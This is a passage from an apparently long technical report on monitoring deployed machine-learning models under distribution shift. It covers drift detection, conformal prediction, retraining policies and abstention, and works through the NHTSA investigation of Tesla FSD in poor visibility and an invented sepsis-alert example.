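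In 40 runs, this method gave no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the right kind of change. With so few runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. Most of the streams also followed simple artificial rules. The diagnosis was useful for deciding whether to retrain. Retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86% after one kind of concept drift, but only from 89.4% to 89.6% after a covariate shift, where it used 2,000 labelled examples.

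The method needs outcomes, and when Oda delayed them by 1,000 observations, it detected concept drift exactly 1,000 observations later. The substation's operator learns the load within the hour, but a clinic may wait months to learn whether a patient recovered. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a detector triggered by a fall in precision never raised an alarm when outcomes arrived a month late. The delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, so a longer run might have produced an alarm, but only after many more decisions.

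When few true outcomes are available, provisional ones from a second model can make an estimate of the error rate more precise. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the true outcomes to correct an error rate estimated from the provisional ones. Suppose a deployed classifier disagrees with the second model on 12% of 10,000 new images. People label another 200 images, on which the classifier is wrong in 15% of cases and disagrees with the second model in 11%. The disagreement rate therefore understates the error rate by about 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is $12+4=16\%$. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, although a poor one makes it less precise.

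One type of monitor raises an alarm only when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. But an average since deployment reacts slowly to a late change. If the error rate is 5% for 100 weeks and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 25 weeks to reach 7%. Label-free versions, such as the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), replace true errors with estimated ones, so they depend on how reliable the estimates remain after a shift.

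Recorded outcomes can be faulty too. If the substation's load meter reads 15 MW too high, the forecast and the recorded load rise together, so the recorded errors stay small. Only an independent measurement, such as a meter further up the line, would expose this fault.

### Out-of-distribution scores and ensemble disagreement

Drift tests examine batches, but an operator often needs a warning about a single input. An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual that input is. Some scores use the model's stated confidence, while others measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation.

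*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither quantity shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. A photograph that contains both a desk and a lamp may leave a classifier unsure which label to give, even if the training data were full of such photographs. Conversely, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and lorries had learned nothing that separates cats from dogs, so a distance-based score distinguished dogs from familiar images barely better than chance (0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

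In tests of 14 larger image networks, each with a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, scores based on confidence wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. Bigger networks with more pretraining did better, but even the largest had overlapping internal representations for some familiar and unfamiliar images, and no score computed from those representations can separate them. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of unusual images improved detection on most tests, but it also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have been able to classify.

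A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can still be poor at detecting errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a detector that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one, and tested it on 54 combinations of image data and network. Even when the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network did not know, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because networks also misclassify familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were brightened or blurred, it also rejected many correct answers. For example, one network still classified 80% of images correctly after moderate brightening.

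The share of missed errors depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and in ordinary use it could be far higher than 7%. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on all unfamiliar ones. Given 1,000 of each, it makes 1,060 errors, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses the 60 errors on familiar images, or about 6% of the total. Given 1,000 familiar images and only 20 unfamiliar ones, the network makes 80 errors, and the same detector misses 60 of them, or 75%.

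This criticism is strongest for images, because nobody can list in advance everything a camera might record. A load-forecasting model has few inputs, so a simple rule can flag −20 °C as colder than any hour in the training data. The flag doesn't show whether the forecast for that hour is wrong, but it gives the operator a reason to check.

Disagreement within an ensemble is another sign of an unreliable prediction. If five networks trained from different starting points give very different forecasts, at least some of them must be wrong. But networks that agree may share an error. Five networks trained on the winter data from the substation with hot summers could all extend the falling line to 35 °C and predict about 80 MW, when the true load is 130 MW. They may also agree when a stuck thermometer gives them all the same false temperature. Li and colleagues add that disagreement tends to shrink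 as familiar training data accumulate, which can make an ensemble worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how informative this disagreement is for numerical forecasts. It tested 12 methods of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets, including concrete strength, power-plant output and the remaining life of jet engines. The hardest test used conditions almost or entirely absent from the training data, such as a heatwave or a new kind of engine fault. There, the width of the ensemble's intervals was a fair guide to which forecasts had larger errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. But the intervals greatly understated the uncertainty, containing only 60% of outcomes instead of the intended 95%.

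### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from past errors without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. For the substation's forecaster, the method could use 99 hours that played no part in training and sort their absolute errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th smallest is 16.4 MW, the 90% interval for the next hour is the forecast plus or minus 16.4 MW.

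This follows from counting the next hour's unknown error together with the 99 known ones. If all 100 come from the same process and their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 16.4 MW. In general, with $n$ past errors and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the limit is the past error with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

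This argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The forecaster can be poor, since larger errors only widen the interval. But exchangeability fails when the next hour differs systematically from the earlier ones, which is why *conformalForecast* (2026), a paper on forecasting software, calls time series a fundamental challenge for the method.

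The 90% is also an average over hours and isn't guaranteed for each one. As with the overload model's calibration, the average can look good because of ordinary hours even if results are poor on the coldest evenings. The probability is also averaged over possible sets of past errors, so with one particular set of 99, the true coverage can easily be 3 percentage points higher or lower.

Lawal and colleagues show how much the coverage of conformal methods depends on training and test data coming from the same conditions. When they did, all four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset, against a target of 95%. In the hardest test, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval, three of them conformal. One task was to forecast the heating needs of buildings with 40% glazing, using models trained on buildings with at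 most 25%. Tree-based models repeated their forecast for 25% glazing, about 22.8 units, when the true average was 25.4. Conformal versions of these models covered only 3% to 4% of outcomes, because they added a margin learned from buildings where the forecasts were accurate.

High coverage did not always make the intervals useful. On a ship-engine dataset, one statistical method's intervals covered every outcome but were twice as wide as the range of possible values. The shift was milder for an air-quality sensor, where a conformal method covered 86% to 93% of outcomes in each month from December to March. Data from before December showed no sign that coverage would drop.

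Careless use of the data can break the guarantee even when the data have not shifted. The jet-engine data contain many readings from each engine. When the researchers let readings from the same engine appear in both the training set and the set of past errors, coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90% for the simplest conformal method, and from 90% to 78% in the stage of engine life with the lowest coverage. The intervals were too narrow because the model's errors are smaller on engines it was trained on than on new ones.

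Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift by giving more weight to past errors from conditions that have become more common. If very cold hours made up 2% of the past data and now make up 30%, each error from a very cold hour counts 15 times and each other error about 0.7 times. But a sample of 99 past hours would contain only about two very cold ones. Those two errors would carry 30% of the total weight and largely determine the interval, so the 99 weighted errors would be only about as informative as 20 equally weighted ones. The correction also assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same.

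### Adaptive conformal inference

Where outcomes arrive continually, the interval can respond to its own misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a working miss rate $\alpha_t$ and update it after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t) .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss (the outcome fell outside the interval) and 0 for a hit, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a wider interval. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, the value used in the paper, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

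Suppose the load at the substation has just started to average 20 MW above forecast. The table covers the first hours after this change, with interval widths based on many forecast errors from before it.

| Hour | $\alpha_t$ | Interval | Load minus forecast | Result | Next $\alpha_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | ±16.4 MW | 22 MW | miss | 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | ±16.7 MW | 25 MW | miss | 0.0910 |
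| 3 | 0.0910 | ±16.9 MW | 12 MW | hit | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | ±16.9 MW | 19 MW | miss | 0.0870 |
| 5 | 0.0870 | ±17.1 MW | | | |

After three misses in four hours, the interval has widened by less than 1 MW. On average, it would take about two days to reach ±26 MW. Larger steps would speed this up but make the width fluctuate more.

Restoring 90% coverage requires an interval of about ±33 MW. Before the change, only one error in a thousand was that large, so the matching $\alpha_t$ is 0.001. A single miss then pushes $\alpha_t$ below zero for about seven hours, during which the method returns infinite intervals. With its store of old errors, the method therefore reaches 90% partly through intervals that are useless to the operator. Replacing old errors with recent ones helps. In a test on share prices, Gibbs and Candès recomputed the widths from the latest 1,250 trading days. At the substation,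 once most of the stored errors date from after the change, a 90% interval is about ±33 MW without a tiny $\alpha_t$.

Infinite intervals are also what make the method's guarantee possible. They can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ can never fall below $-\gamma$, and by the same reasoning it can never rise above $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates over $T$ steps then gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma} ,$$

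whatever happens to the data. For the substation the right-hand side is $181/T$. After a year of hourly forecasts, the miss rate must be within about 2 percentage points of 10%. After a week the bound is above 100% and so guarantees nothing. As *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, this is weaker than the ordinary conformal guarantee, because it concerns only the average over the whole stream. A method that gave infinite intervals for nine hours and an impossibly narrow one for the tenth would satisfy it.

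The method did much better than that in practice. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 shares and reported good coverage over two-year periods for all of them. Intervals without the update clearly failed on four of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

Widening the interval is a poor substitute for correcting the forecast. Averaging 24 hourly errors would give an estimated bias of 20 MW at the substation, give or take about 2 MW if the errors are independent. Adding 20 MW to each forecast restores 90% coverage with the original ±16.4 MW. For a forecast of 100 MW, the widened interval runs from 67 to 133 MW and the corrected one from 103.6 to 136.4 MW. Although the widened interval is twice as wide, its upper limit is lower, so the load would exceed that limit in 10% of hours instead of 5%. High loads are the ones that threaten the transformer.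 The operator also needs to know what caused the bias. If it was a faulty thermometer, the correction has to end when someone replaces it, or the forecasts will be 20 MW too high.

### When to retrain

Retraining can correct a forecast more thoroughly than adding a constant, but it takes money and staff time. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes, and how well the old and new models will perform, which nobody knows in advance.

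Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on one dataset of 1,347,681 loans issued between 2007 and 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained a tree-based model on loans from before 2010 and followed it through nine yearly groups. The triggered policy acted only after a large enough shift in the inputs. It then used the model's accuracy and calibration to choose between retraining the model and recalibrating it, which adjusts the stated probabilities. Ranking accuracy in the table is the probability that the model rates a defaulting loan as riskier than a repaid one, where 0.5 is chance. Instability is the average yearly change in ranking accuracy and calibration error combined.

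| Policy | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error | Instability | Cost units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Rahman and Tabassum conclude that triggered updates cut costs by 73% compared with yearly retraining and give slightly steadier performance. The researchers assigned these costs rather than measuring them, counting 5 units for each retraining and 1 for each recalibration. The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, which comes to 7 units. The reported total is 12, so it probably includes 5 units for the initial training, which the researchers did not count for the policy without updates.

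The difference in stability is too small to rely on with nine yearly observations, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. The researchers also chose the triggers after seeing how the inputs shifted over all nine years. A lender in 2010 could not have done that, and would not have known within a year which of its new loans would default. The most useful result may be that yearly recalibration improved average calibration but made performance less steady, because each year's correction partly fitted that year's chance variations.

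Dasari reached a more favourable view of fixed retraining schedules after 3,933 simulated runs. Each policy could retrain only a limited number of times, and each new model took time to enter service. The table gives accuracy after the drift for models that did not change between retrainings.

| Data | Fixed schedule | Error above a threshold | ADWIN alarm | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
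| Network intrusions | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loan defaults | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

On the artificial data, 66% to 77% of the retrainings triggered by the error threshold were responses to random fluctuations before the drift began. ADWIN, by contrast, often failed to react to gradual drift. Triggers did slightly better than schedules only when the data switched back and forth between two patterns, and that advantage could have been chance. A schedule can also be too frequent to carry out. When a new model took 520 time steps to prepare and the schedule called for one every 500, half the planned retrainings never happened.

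Regular retraining gave the most accurate predictions in both studies, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rahman and Tabassum favor triggers because they save money, while Dasari gave every policy the same budget. In Dasari's runs, the choice of policy hardly mattered if the model also made a small adjustment after every example. That result covers only a simple linear model that receives each outcome immediately.

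Neither study covered faulty data, which can turn retraining into a source of error. An automatic trigger is likely to start retraining just when a fault has raised the errors. Suppose the substation's thermometer sticks at 5 °C for several weeks, while the true temperature averages −5 °C and the load averages 100 MW. At a real 5 °C the load is 80 MW. If a quarter of the training hours labelled 5 °C come from those weeks, the forecast that minimizes squared error at 5 °C becomes $0.75\times80+0.25\times100=85$ MW. Once the thermometer is replaced, the retrained model is 5 MW too high on every mild evening, when the old model would have been right. Liang's experiment with building meters, where faults in one training row in a thousand raised the error by 86%, suggests the damage can be much larger.

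Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the instruments before retraining, testing the new model on data they trust, and keeping the old model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats retraining, warning staff, returning to an earlier model, and doing nothing as separate responses. Warning staff is the most useful response to a sensor fault because a person has to repair the sensor.

### Abstention and fallback

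A model can also answer only when its confidence is above a threshold and pass the remaining cases to a person or a simpler system. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate but leaves more cases unanswered. Suppose the substation's overload model has covered 1,000 hours:

| Stated confidence | Hours | Right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 97% |
| Medium | 300 | 85% |
| Low | 100 | 60% |

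If the model answers every time, it is wrong in 10.3% of hours. If it declines the low-confidence hours, it answers 90% of the time, and 7% of those answers are wrong. If it answers only when its confidence is high, its error rate falls to 3%, but someone else has to handle the 400 hours it declines.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such results with those of an ideal model that ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. The overload model is right in 897 hours, so with ideal ranking it could answer 897 times without an error. Actual models fall short because some outcomes are unpredictable, a model may be too simple, and its confidence may rank cases in the wrong order.

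Better calibration does little to improve how a model ranks its predictions by confidence. If a correction turns every 95% into 88% and every 90% into 80%, the stated numbers may become accurate, but the model still declines the same cases first. In tests on photographs from 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the ranking almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. The shortfall from a perfect ranking grew when they distorted the images, and also when tissue samples came from a different hospital. A confidence threshold chosen on familiar data therefore does not guarantee the same error rate after the data change.

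Theoretical results reviewed in *Learning When to Stop* (2026) imply that a method can guarantee reliability under arbitrary data shift only if it makes assumptions about the shift or is allowed not to answer. In the engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues, weighted conformal prediction abstained by returning an infinite interval whenever it had too few relevant past errors. In the hardest version of the tests, it declined 85% of cases on average. For most of the cases it answered, its intervals contained close to the target 95% of outcomes. For concrete strength, however, it answered only 3% of cases, and its intervals contained just 67% of those outcomes.

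Abstention lowers the whole system's error rate only if the fallback is wrong less often than the model would be on the same cases. If an engineer takes over the overload model's 100 low-confidence hours and is wrong in 20% of them, the overall error rate falls from 10.3% to $0.9\times7+0.1\times20=8.3\%$. If the hours are hard enough that the engineer is wrong in 45% of them, the overall rate rises to 10.8%, because the model would have been wrong in only 40%. Operators therefore need to test the fallback on the cases it will actually receive, which are harder than average. They also need enough staff for surges, since a cold spell can produce most of a winter's difficult hours in a week.

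A fallback should also not depend on the input that failed. A simpler forecaster that uses the same stuck thermometer will make much the same mistake as the main model. One that repeats the load from an hour earlier doesn't need the temperature and would follow the cold evening's rising load an hour late. It is less accurate than the main model on a normal day, and it would fail if the load meter stuck.

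## Failures in driver assistance and hospital care

When a model passes difficult cases to a person, safety depends on how well the handover works. An engineer at the substation might have an hour to check a doubtful forecast, but a driver may have only seconds to take over from a driver-assistance system. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating this kind of handover in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) since October 2024.

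### Cameras that have to check themselves

FSD can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it. Until mid-2021, Tesla used both cameras and radar to observe the road. It then began moving to cameras alone and sent new and existing cars a software update with a degradation detection system. This system is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

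Judging whether camera images are clear enough to rely on is harder than checking a thermometer. A temperature reading of 80 °C is obviously wrong, but a camera that is working properly can still produce an image of fog. The system also has to judge the cameras largely from their own images, and if fog hides a stopped lorry, the image may look much like one of an empty road in fog. Radar could have provided an independent check, because radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than light does.

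### The nine crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024) after four crashes in which a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone.

By 18 March 2026, when the agency closed that evaluation, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its vision, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD gave no alert or gave one too late for the driver to react. In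 each of these crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA opened an engineering analysis on the same day. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. According to NHTSA's opening document, the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, and adds six recent incidents that may be related. The larger number counts cars equipped with FSD, most of which have presumably never had such a crash. NHTSA has not found a defect, but it says the available data "raise concerns" about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's detection system.

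Tesla started work on that update on 28 June 2024, one day after it sent NHTSA its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla itself estimates that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time, but not that it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

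Even a complete list of crashes would not show how often the detection system fails, because timely alerts tend to prevent crashes and so keep those cases off the list. Suppose FSD meets an obstacle in thick fog 10,000 times and warns the driver in time on 9,900 of them. In the other 100 cases the alert comes late or not at all, and ten of the cars crash. Every crash on the list then has a late or missing alert, although the system worked 99% of the time. The nine actual crashes are good evidence that such failures happen, but they can't show whether FSD is more or less dangerous in fog than a person driving alone. That comparison would require knowing how far each has driven in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but does not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

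### Tesla's case for cameras and for driver responsibility

Tesla says better processing of camera data can deal with poor visibility. In April 2025, it told investors that it had developed "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the degradation from glare. In reply to a post about fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

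The claim about glare is plausible if the camera's sensor records the details of a bright scene and later processing discards them, because software that works closer to the raw readings could recover them. If the light is so strong that a whole area of the sensor gives its maximum reading, there is no detail in that area to recover. Fog and dust scatter the light before it reaches the camera, so an improvement in glare is weak evidence of an improvement in those conditions.

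Tesla also claims in a post that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare", because its global fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes, as much as a person might drive in 50 years. This doesn't answer the concern about the nine crashes, since NHTSA calls glare, fog and dust relatively common. It matters more how many examples of these conditions the detection system learned from and whether Tesla labelled them correctly. NHTSA asks for those numbers in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests.

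There is also a general engineering argument for using a single kind of sensor. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose which reading to use. It may brake hard for a harmless metal sign or ignore a real car. Removing the radar prevents this conflict but also removes a useful warning. If the sensors disagree in a dust cloud, that is a reason to slow down, even if the software can't determine which sensor is right.

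In its July letter, NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the suggestive title alone isn't evidence that Tesla's engineers wanted to keep radar.

Tesla's other defence is that the driver is responsible. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, about a separate NHTSA investigation of FSD, reports Tesla saying it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla's website advertises that FSD "Drives for You", and a footnote in smaller print says that active supervision is required and the car is not autonomous.

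In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla or Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla posted that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. In another, Musk replied to someone who asked about texting while using FSD, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." A driver who has read these statements could reasonably worry less about fog than one who has read only the footnote.

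Courts can divide responsibility for a crash. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, an older and different Tesla system, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Digital Trends (2026).

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the individual crashes, photon counting and alerts to drivers. Much of the evidence may stay confidential. Tesla had claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier answer, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version exists. Digital Trends still treated the investigation as under way in October 2026. No news of a recall or a closing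 decision had appeared by 5 December, though that doesn't prove the case was still open.

### Why the driver may react too late

The driver is FSD's fallback, and a fallback needs time. Take a car travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle. If the driver needs a time $t_r$ to react and the brakes then slow the car at a rate $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} .$$

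A car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, needs 109 metres to stop if the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly at 7 m/s². It covers 45 metres before the driver brakes and 64 metres during braking. The alert therefore has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. A driver looking at a phone who takes 4 seconds to react needs 184 metres, or just over 6 seconds of warning. With one second of warning, the obstacle is 30 metres away, and the car hits it before even the attentive driver brakes.

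Suppose dust limits the cameras' view to 60 metres. At this speed, an alert issued only once the obstacle is visible always comes too late, however quickly the software recognises it. To be useful, an alert must warn of the dust itself, before any obstacle appears. Alternatively, the car could slow to about 73 km/h, a speed from which the attentive driver could stop within 60 metres.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for each part of this delay separately: how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it appears, how soon the system then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

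Making a detector more sensitive so that it alerts earlier also causes more false alarms. Suppose the cameras' vision is dangerously poor in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. The table compares two thresholds for the same imaginary detector.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous minutes detected | 90 | 60 |
| Dangerous minutes missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
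| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 38% |

With the sensitive threshold, eleven in twelve alerts would be false, and a driver who noticed this might start to ignore them. The strict threshold gives fewer false alerts but misses four times as many dangerous minutes. NHTSA asks about this trade-off in its letter, requesting details of every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any increase in real problems missed.

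The form of the alert also matters. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. Without the chime, a driver who is looking away from the screen can miss the alert, though a quieter alert might be sensible if the old one was often wrong.

People also pay less attention to a system that usually works, an effect that researchers call automation complacency. Digital Trends describes it as a risk with FSD but gives no measurement of its size. If a system failed on 1% of trips, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 trips in a row without a failure ($0.99^{300}$), and a driver who had seen those trips might feel that it was almost perfect. If all 300 trips were in clear weather, they would also give the driver very little evidence about how the system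 performs in fog. The driver's trust, like the model, is based on past conditions, and it may not fall when conditions change.

NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver can see fog through the windscreen but cannot see how well the software is working in it. The screen can look normal while it still shows a planned path.

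Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is paying attention. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's manual says that this monitoring does not activate in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Many drivers wear sunglasses when the sun is low, so glare could impair both the car's view of the road and its check on the driver. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car on a closed section of motorway in California and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and there is no evidence so far that poor visibility played a part.

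### A warning system in a hospital

Hospital staff usually have longer than a driver to respond to an alert, but they receive alerts about many patients at once. A hypothetical hospital uses a model to check patients for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model estimates each patient's risk from their temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood tests, and alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a threshold. The figures in this example are invented.

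In an ordinary month the hospital has 2,000 patients, and 100 of them develop sepsis. The model flags 70 of those 100, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is 70%. It also flags 190 of the 1,900 patients without sepsis, so staff check 260 patients to find 70 cases.

A model with a sensitivity of 70% can still be of little use. Suppose it alerts for 70 of 100 patients with sepsis, but 40 of those alerts come after a doctor has already suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics. Only 30 alerts could have brought treatment forward, so the useful sensitivity is 30%. The difference can be especially large if the model's inputs include the antibiotic order, because the model would then learn that patients on antibiotics often have sepsis, which their doctors already suspect. This is the same kind of shortcut as relying on ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. For the same model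 and patients, a developer who counts every alert during a patient's stay would report a sensitivity of 70%, while a hospital that counts only alerts before treatment would measure 30%.

Now a new respiratory virus arrives. The hospital postpones planned operations, so the number of patients falls to 1,400, and 70 of them develop sepsis. Another 580 have the virus without sepsis. Many of these have a fever and breathe quickly, and the model flags half of the 580. It still flags 70% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of the patients with neither.

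| | Ordinary month | Epidemic month |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 70 |
| Of these, flagged | 70 | 49 |
| False alarms | 190 | 365 |
| Total alerts | 260 | 414 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 27% | 12% |

The hospital has 30% fewer patients but 59% more alerts. Every reading is accurate, but fever and fast breathing now often have another cause, so this is concept drift. As with the rooftop solar panels, adding a missing input, here the result of a virus test, might fix much of the problem.

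The model's sensitivity is still 70%, so a monthly report on sensitivity alone would show no problem. But suppose each check takes ten minutes and the staff have time for only 260 checks. If they can't tell which alerts are real, they will reach about 63% of the flagged patients, including about 31 of the 49 who have sepsis. The hospital now acts on alerts for 44% of its sepsis patients, compared with 70% before. A higher threshold would cut alerts but miss more cases.

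Staff can also rely too much on the absence of an alert. In the ordinary month, 30 of the 1,740 patients without an alert develop sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowers a patient's estimated risk from 5% to 1.7%, but not to zero. Suppose that doctors without the model would have caught 24 of those 30 cases early, but catch only 15 once they start treating the absence of an alert as reassurance. The model would then have to lead to earlier treatment for nine other patients just to offset the nine cases that doctors no longer catch early. Measuring the model's accuracy on stored records can't reveal this harm, because the doctors who produced those records did not have the model.

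### Wrong perception, failure to notice and failure to warn in time

Suppose a car with FSD engaged hits a stopped vehicle in a dust cloud. The software may never have detected the vehicle, which is a perception error. The degradation system may have missed that the cameras' view was too poor, which is a failure to notice. Or it may have detected the problem but alerted the driver only half a second before the crash, which is a failure to warn in time. All of these can happen in one crash, and the damage to the car won't show which did.

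Failures to see, to notice poor vision and to warn the driver need different repairs. Photon counting is meant to improve perception in glare. The update that Tesla thinks may have affected three crashes changed the system for noticing poor vision. Changing the colour and sound of the alert affects only the warning. Noticing and warning both have to work, because the system can't give a loud, early alert about a problem it hasn't noticed, and noticing more doesn't help if the alert still comes one second before impact. In its letter, NHTSA distinguishes the two by asking for alerts the driver could see or hear and, separately, for any that were "non-driver facing".

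A fix to one part of a system can weaken another. In its letter, NHTSA asks whether Tesla changed the detection system's thresholds because of photon counting. If engineers made the system slower to issue warnings because the cameras now handle glare better, it might also become slower to warn about fog, where photon counting may help less. NHTSA does not say that this happened, but a test that covered only glare would not detect it.

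In the hospital, the model's predictions are wrong for the 30 patients with sepsis whom it never flags. When the virus arrives, the model does not detect that its estimates have become unreliable, and it continues to give feverish patients the same high risk as before. The 40 alerts that come after the antibiotics are correct but too late to help. More training data might reduce the missed cases, and a monitor that compares alerts with later diagnoses could reveal the false alarms. Neither would necessarily make the correct alerts arrive earlier, since an accurate and well-calibrated model can still assign a high risk only once the doctor is already sure of the diagnosis.

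## What safety engineering and regulation ask of AI components

A company that wants a model to control dangerous equipment needs evidence beforehand that harmful failures will be rare. The direct way to get it is to run the model many times and count the failures. For a system that hardly ever fails, this takes more trials than most companies can run.

### How many clean trials it takes

Take a model that fails in each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

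$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

To show that a model fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, engineers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

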